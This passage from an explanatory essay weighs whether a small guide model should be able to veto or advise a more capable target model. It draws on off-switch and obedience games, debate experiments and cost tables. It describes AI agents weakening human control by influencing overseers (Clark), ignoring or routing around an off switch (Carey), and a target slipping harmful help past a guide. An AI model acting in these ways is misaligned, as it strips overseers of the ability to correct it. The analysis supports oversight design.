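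The link between capability and alignment is the weakest part of the argument. The first section's findings on honesty and sycophancy count against it, since larger or newer models were sometimes worse or no better. The narrower claim that more capable models better understand what people want is more plausible, but a model can understand a preference without acting on it. The best reason to trust an aligned target is that it has done well on alignment tests, which a developer can check directly instead of relying on the model's size.

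Even a model that is clearly stronger overall can be wrong where a weaker one is right. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of four models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. The best single model answered 29% correctly, but at least one team member was right on 47.5%. A weaker model therefore had the right answer on roughly a quarter of the questions that the best model got wrong, though some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses.

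The premise about costs depends on the subject. It is reasonable for a question about grammar and unreasonable for one about making a weapon.

### The case for an outside check

The opposing argument is that a capable model with the wrong aims most needs an outside check, because it can do the most damage. Its confidence doesn't remove that need, because confidence is evidence of good values only if models with good values are more confident than models with bad ones, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. For example, the politically slanted target in the section on reward models preferred its slanted answer by nine to one.

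The deference rule can account for the possibility that the target has the wrong aims. Suppose there is a 2% chance of this on some kind of request, in which case the target is wrong in every disagreement and each error does 500 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Using the earlier figures for the other 98%, and counting an ordinary error as one unit of harm, the expected harm per disagreement is about 10.2 units from following the target and 0.8 from following the guide. The guide should prevail even though the target is still right about 78% of the time. The two options break even when an error caused by wrong aims is about 29 times as harmful as an ordinary one. An arithmetic mistake would rarely be that serious, so this supports giving the guide authority only over dangerous matters.

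Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent may have reason to weaken human control even if its goal is benign. If the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction, any chance that people will override it lowers its expected success. A goal of promoting human welfare would rule out killing the people who hold the override, but it might not rule out influencing them or becoming indispensable, because they are so few that any loss to them barely affects total welfare.

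Clark's argument is theoretical, and Clark accepts that people dispute how many real systems have settled goals in this sense. The argument also concerns people who can shut an agent down, which is a much stronger safeguard than a small guide. Still, if the argument is right, a target shouldn't decide for itself whether anything may overrule it.

### The off-switch game

Researchers have studied a similar question in formal models where a robot decides whether to obey a person. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot with a plan that is worth U to a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure of U. It has three options:

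- It can carry out the plan immediately, which yields U.
- It can propose the plan and wait. The human then allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

A rational human allows the plan only if U is positive, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Its advantage over the better of the other two options is

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) )

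Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average, but waiting is worth 7, because the human will block the plan if it is bad. The advantage of 3 depends on the robot's doubt, and waiting would add nothing if the robot were certain that the plan was good.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is worth 7 − 10e, which is more than 4 only if e is below 30%, the robot's own chance of being wrong about the plan. A robot that was 95% sure would wait only for a human who erred less than 5% of the time. In this example, the off-switch game agrees with the deference rule for when all mistakes are equally bad: whoever is less likely to be wrong should decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't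 offer its passenger an off switch.

They also analyze a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the plan, π′ is its slope, and a correction means the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more attractive when the robot is unsure and the human's choices closely follow the plan's real value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

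Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct, but one that is too uncertain will be ineffective.

### When disobedience pays

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a setting where a human gives a robot an order in each round. The human knows their own preferences but sometimes chooses badly. The robot doesn't know those preferences, so it estimates them from all the orders so far, then takes the action that seems best, which may not be the one the human ordered.

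Milli and colleagues measure two things. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward it gets compared with always obeying:

Δ = E[ reward for the robot's action − reward for the ordered action ]

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* proves that a robot with a correct model of the human never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and that blind obedience is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational. The robot's long-run advantage over the obedient one is larger when the human makes more errors, but it learns more slowly because the orders are less informative. Eventually it obeys only the orders that are best for the human.

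An aligned target with a weaker guide resembles the robot, but the guide is a less reliable source of information about preferences than the human. In both models, the human's decisions are informative because they depend on the human's actual preferences. A small guide has only learned an approximation of what people want, and the target may have learned a better one. These results therefore support deferring to people more strongly than they support deferring to a small model.

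### When the machine's model of people is wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this problem to later work. Milli and colleagues simulated robots that choose among ten actions using an estimate of how much the human cares about each of ten features. Robots with an incomplete list of features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose list included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is safer to give a robot too many features than too few. A target whose training never covered an organization's rules on medical advice might similarly treat a justified objection from the guide as a mistake.

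They also propose a way to detect the problem. The robot always obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence of the human's preferences. If it chooses the preferences that best explain the order, it should nearly always arrive at the action the human ordered. If it often arrives at a different one, its model is probably missing something, and it continues to obey. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

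Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an error can make even an uncertain robot ignore correction. In Carey's game, a risky plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe plan is worth 1. Only the human knows the value of the risky plan. There is also a 10% chance that a sign error in the reward function makes the robot value the risky plan at either 2 or 54.

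The faulty robot is still unsure which value is right, but both are higher than 1, so nothing the human says can change its choice. In 5% of games this leads to a loss of 50, an average of 2.5 per game, which is more than the human can gain in the other games. An off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to respond to it. If the programmers hard-code the robot to stop when told, the human can secure an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe plan and stopping a robot that disobeys. But if the robot can take a route where the switch isn't available, the human again loses on average.

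Carey concludes that control shouldn't depend on getting the robot's whole model of human preferences right. A system is better if it stays correctable as long as one small, verified component works. This is an argument for letting a simple guide overrule a capable target, provided the guide's task is narrow enough for the developer to test thoroughly.

### How models treat experts in a team

Researchers have measured deference between language models in group discussions. These experiments measure accuracy, not alignment, and the models influence one another through text rather than token scores or training labels.

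Pappu and colleagues borrowed several tasks from research on human teams. In one, four models rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon. One member, the expert, gets NASA's reasoning about the items, and the team discusses the ranking for four rounds. The members were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both already aligned. The non-experts had less information than the expert but were not necessarily less capable.

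Even when the researchers told the team who the expert was, the team's ranking error was 82% higher than the expert's. It was 59% higher on a similar task about survival at sea and 74% higher on one about choosing a student president. Human teams in earlier studies usually matched their expert once they knew who it was.

An AI model then classified the behavior in 30 discussions of each task, and two people checked a sample of its classifications. On the Moon task, teams whose non-experts deferred more often tended to have a smaller shortfall (a correlation of −0.44), while teams with more compromise, meaning proposals to meet in the middle, tended to have a larger one (+0.55). The correlations were −0.68 and +0.69 on the student president task and weren't statistically significant on the survival at sea task. These correlations don't prove that deference improved the rankings, because non-experts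 may have deferred more when the expert explained things well.

Compromise also limits any one member's influence, which is useful if nobody knows whether that member is an expert or a saboteur. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results were barely worse.

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of more varied models on standard benchmarks, with 100 questions from each.

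| Accuracy (%) | Best single model | Team, not told who is best | Team, told who is best on each question | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

Without help, the teams scored below their best member on every test, although most of the differences are too small to mean much individually. The teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests when they were told which member was best on each question. The researchers used the correct answers to identify that member, which a developer couldn't do in practice. But the results support the idea behind the "identifiable tenth", that a weaker model is most useful when the software can identify where that model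 is strong.

### What a weaker debater does to stronger ones

In the Moon task, the outsider knew more than the rest of the team. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested a case closer to interference, where the outsider is weaker. Each model answers a question, reads the others' reasoning and answers again, for two rounds. The group's answer is the majority vote.

The clearest comparison involves Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already aligned, and an early Mistral 7B chat model that was much weaker on all three tests. The table gives the accuracy of the group's vote before and after debate.

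| Accuracy (%) | One Mistral alone | One Llama alone | Three Llamas | Two Llamas and a Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 41.6 | 57.0 | 63.0 → 58.6 | 58.2 → 50.2 |
| MMLU | 34.0 | 55.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 43.6 |
| School mathematics | 34.2 | 76.4 | 87.6 → 84.2 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

Debate lowered accuracy even among three Llamas, but about twice as much when the weaker model replaced one of them. On common sense and MMLU, the mixed group scored well below a single Llama working alone. The stronger GPT-4o-mini was less affected. Two copies of it lost 2.2, 2.0 and 0.4 points after debating with a Mistral, all within the margin of error.

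Across the experiments, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else agreed with it. Telling them that only correct answers would earn a reward didn't solve the problem.

Having the models vote without discussion avoids some of this interference. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that a single misinformed model can persuade the others in a debate but stays in the minority in a vote. On a set of ethics questions, debate did worse than voting for all three models tested.

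*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on questions about knowledge, moral judgment, safety and refusal. Each group consisted of three copies of one aligned model, so there was no weaker member. Debate raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point compared with an initial vote. But after debate, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than when they reconsidered separately. After twelve rounds on questions where they had first disagreed, the three copies provided about as much independent evidence as one. If a target and its guide agree only after exchanging views, their agreement is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

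### A veto on a narrow matter

One workable arrangement is to give the guide a veto over a specific kind of request and no influence elsewhere. A veto can add needless refusals, but it can't make the target give harmful help that it would have refused. The guide also can't worsen the target's arithmetic the way the TinyLlama safety guide did when the software mixed that guide's probabilities into every response.

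The guide needs a clear standard to apply. Laddha and colleagues found that small models could judge answers fairly well when given the correct answer for comparison. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, judged 88% correctly, compared with nearly 90% for the best 14-billion-parameter model. Some of the answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model, so a small judge can evaluate a much larger one. These scores are less impressive than they look because most of the answers on some tests were right, so a judge that approved everything would also have scored well on those tests. For refusals, the equivalent of a correct answer might be a short written policy with examples, though Laddha and colleagues didn't test that.

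The target shouldn't decide which requests the veto covers, because a target with the wrong aims could misclassify them. It could also get around the veto, like Carey's robot, by giving harmful help in a form the guide doesn't recognize.

### Advice that the target may reject

Another option is to show the guide's objection to the target and let the target decide. This suits subjects where the target is reliable and the guide occasionally notices something useful. It offers little protection if the target has the wrong aims, because the target could ignore the objection.

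A well-meaning target may have the opposite problem. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models two-option questions about the latitude of cities, then gave them the answer and stated accuracy of a fictitious adviser model. On such questions, a model should switch to the adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer.

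The main model, Gemma 3 12B, switched answers far too readily when it couldn't see its earlier answer. With an adviser that was right 60% of the time, it was more likely than not to switch unless its confidence was above about 92%. Even with an adviser that was right half the time, no better than a coin toss, the threshold was 77%. On average, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have.

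Showing Gemma its own earlier answer reduced how often it switched when the adviser disagreed, from 85% of cases to 39%. A developer could therefore have the target answer before it sees the guide's objection, and keep that answer in view. This would protect good answers, but it could also make the target ignore good advice.

The description of the guide matters too. Batra and colleagues found that a stated track record influenced models more than a professional title did, so telling the target how often the guide has been right about similar requests is better than calling the guide a "safety expert". However, Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that the target may still overreact.

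### Referral to a person

The software can also hold the response and ask a person to decide. This makes sense when the stakes are high and neither model has a good record on that kind of request. That person must be less likely to make a mistake than the model that would otherwise decide, and the benefit must justify the delay.

Suppose that the narrow area covers 80% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones among the 1,000 from earlier. Suppose also that a target that receives the guide's objections as advice accepts 70% of the objections to harmful answers and 20% of the objections to harmless ones, and that a human reviewer is right 95% of the time. The last column counts each needless refusal as 1 and each harmful answer as 100, and leaves out the reviewer's time.

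| Arrangement | Needless refusals | Harmful answers | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 20 | 1.00 | 0 | 120 |
| Guide can veto any answer | 311 | 0.01 | 0 | 312 |
| Guide can veto answers in the narrow area | 34 | 0.21 | 0 | 55 |
| Guide advises on every answer | 78 | 0.31 | 0 | 109 |
| Person reviews the guide's objections in the narrow area | 21 | 0.25 | 15 | 45 |

The narrow arrangements do better in these invented figures because the area contains most of the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones. If it contained half of each, the guide's veto would raise needless refusals from 20 to 165 and the total penalty from 120 to 216, which is worse than using no guide.

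A developer who doesn't know these rates can adapt the trial period that Milli and colleagues propose. At first, the guide's veto stands, the software records what the target would have answered, and people review a sample of those answers. If a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, the veto is worth keeping for a given kind of request until reviewers find that the target was right in more than 99% of vetoed cases.
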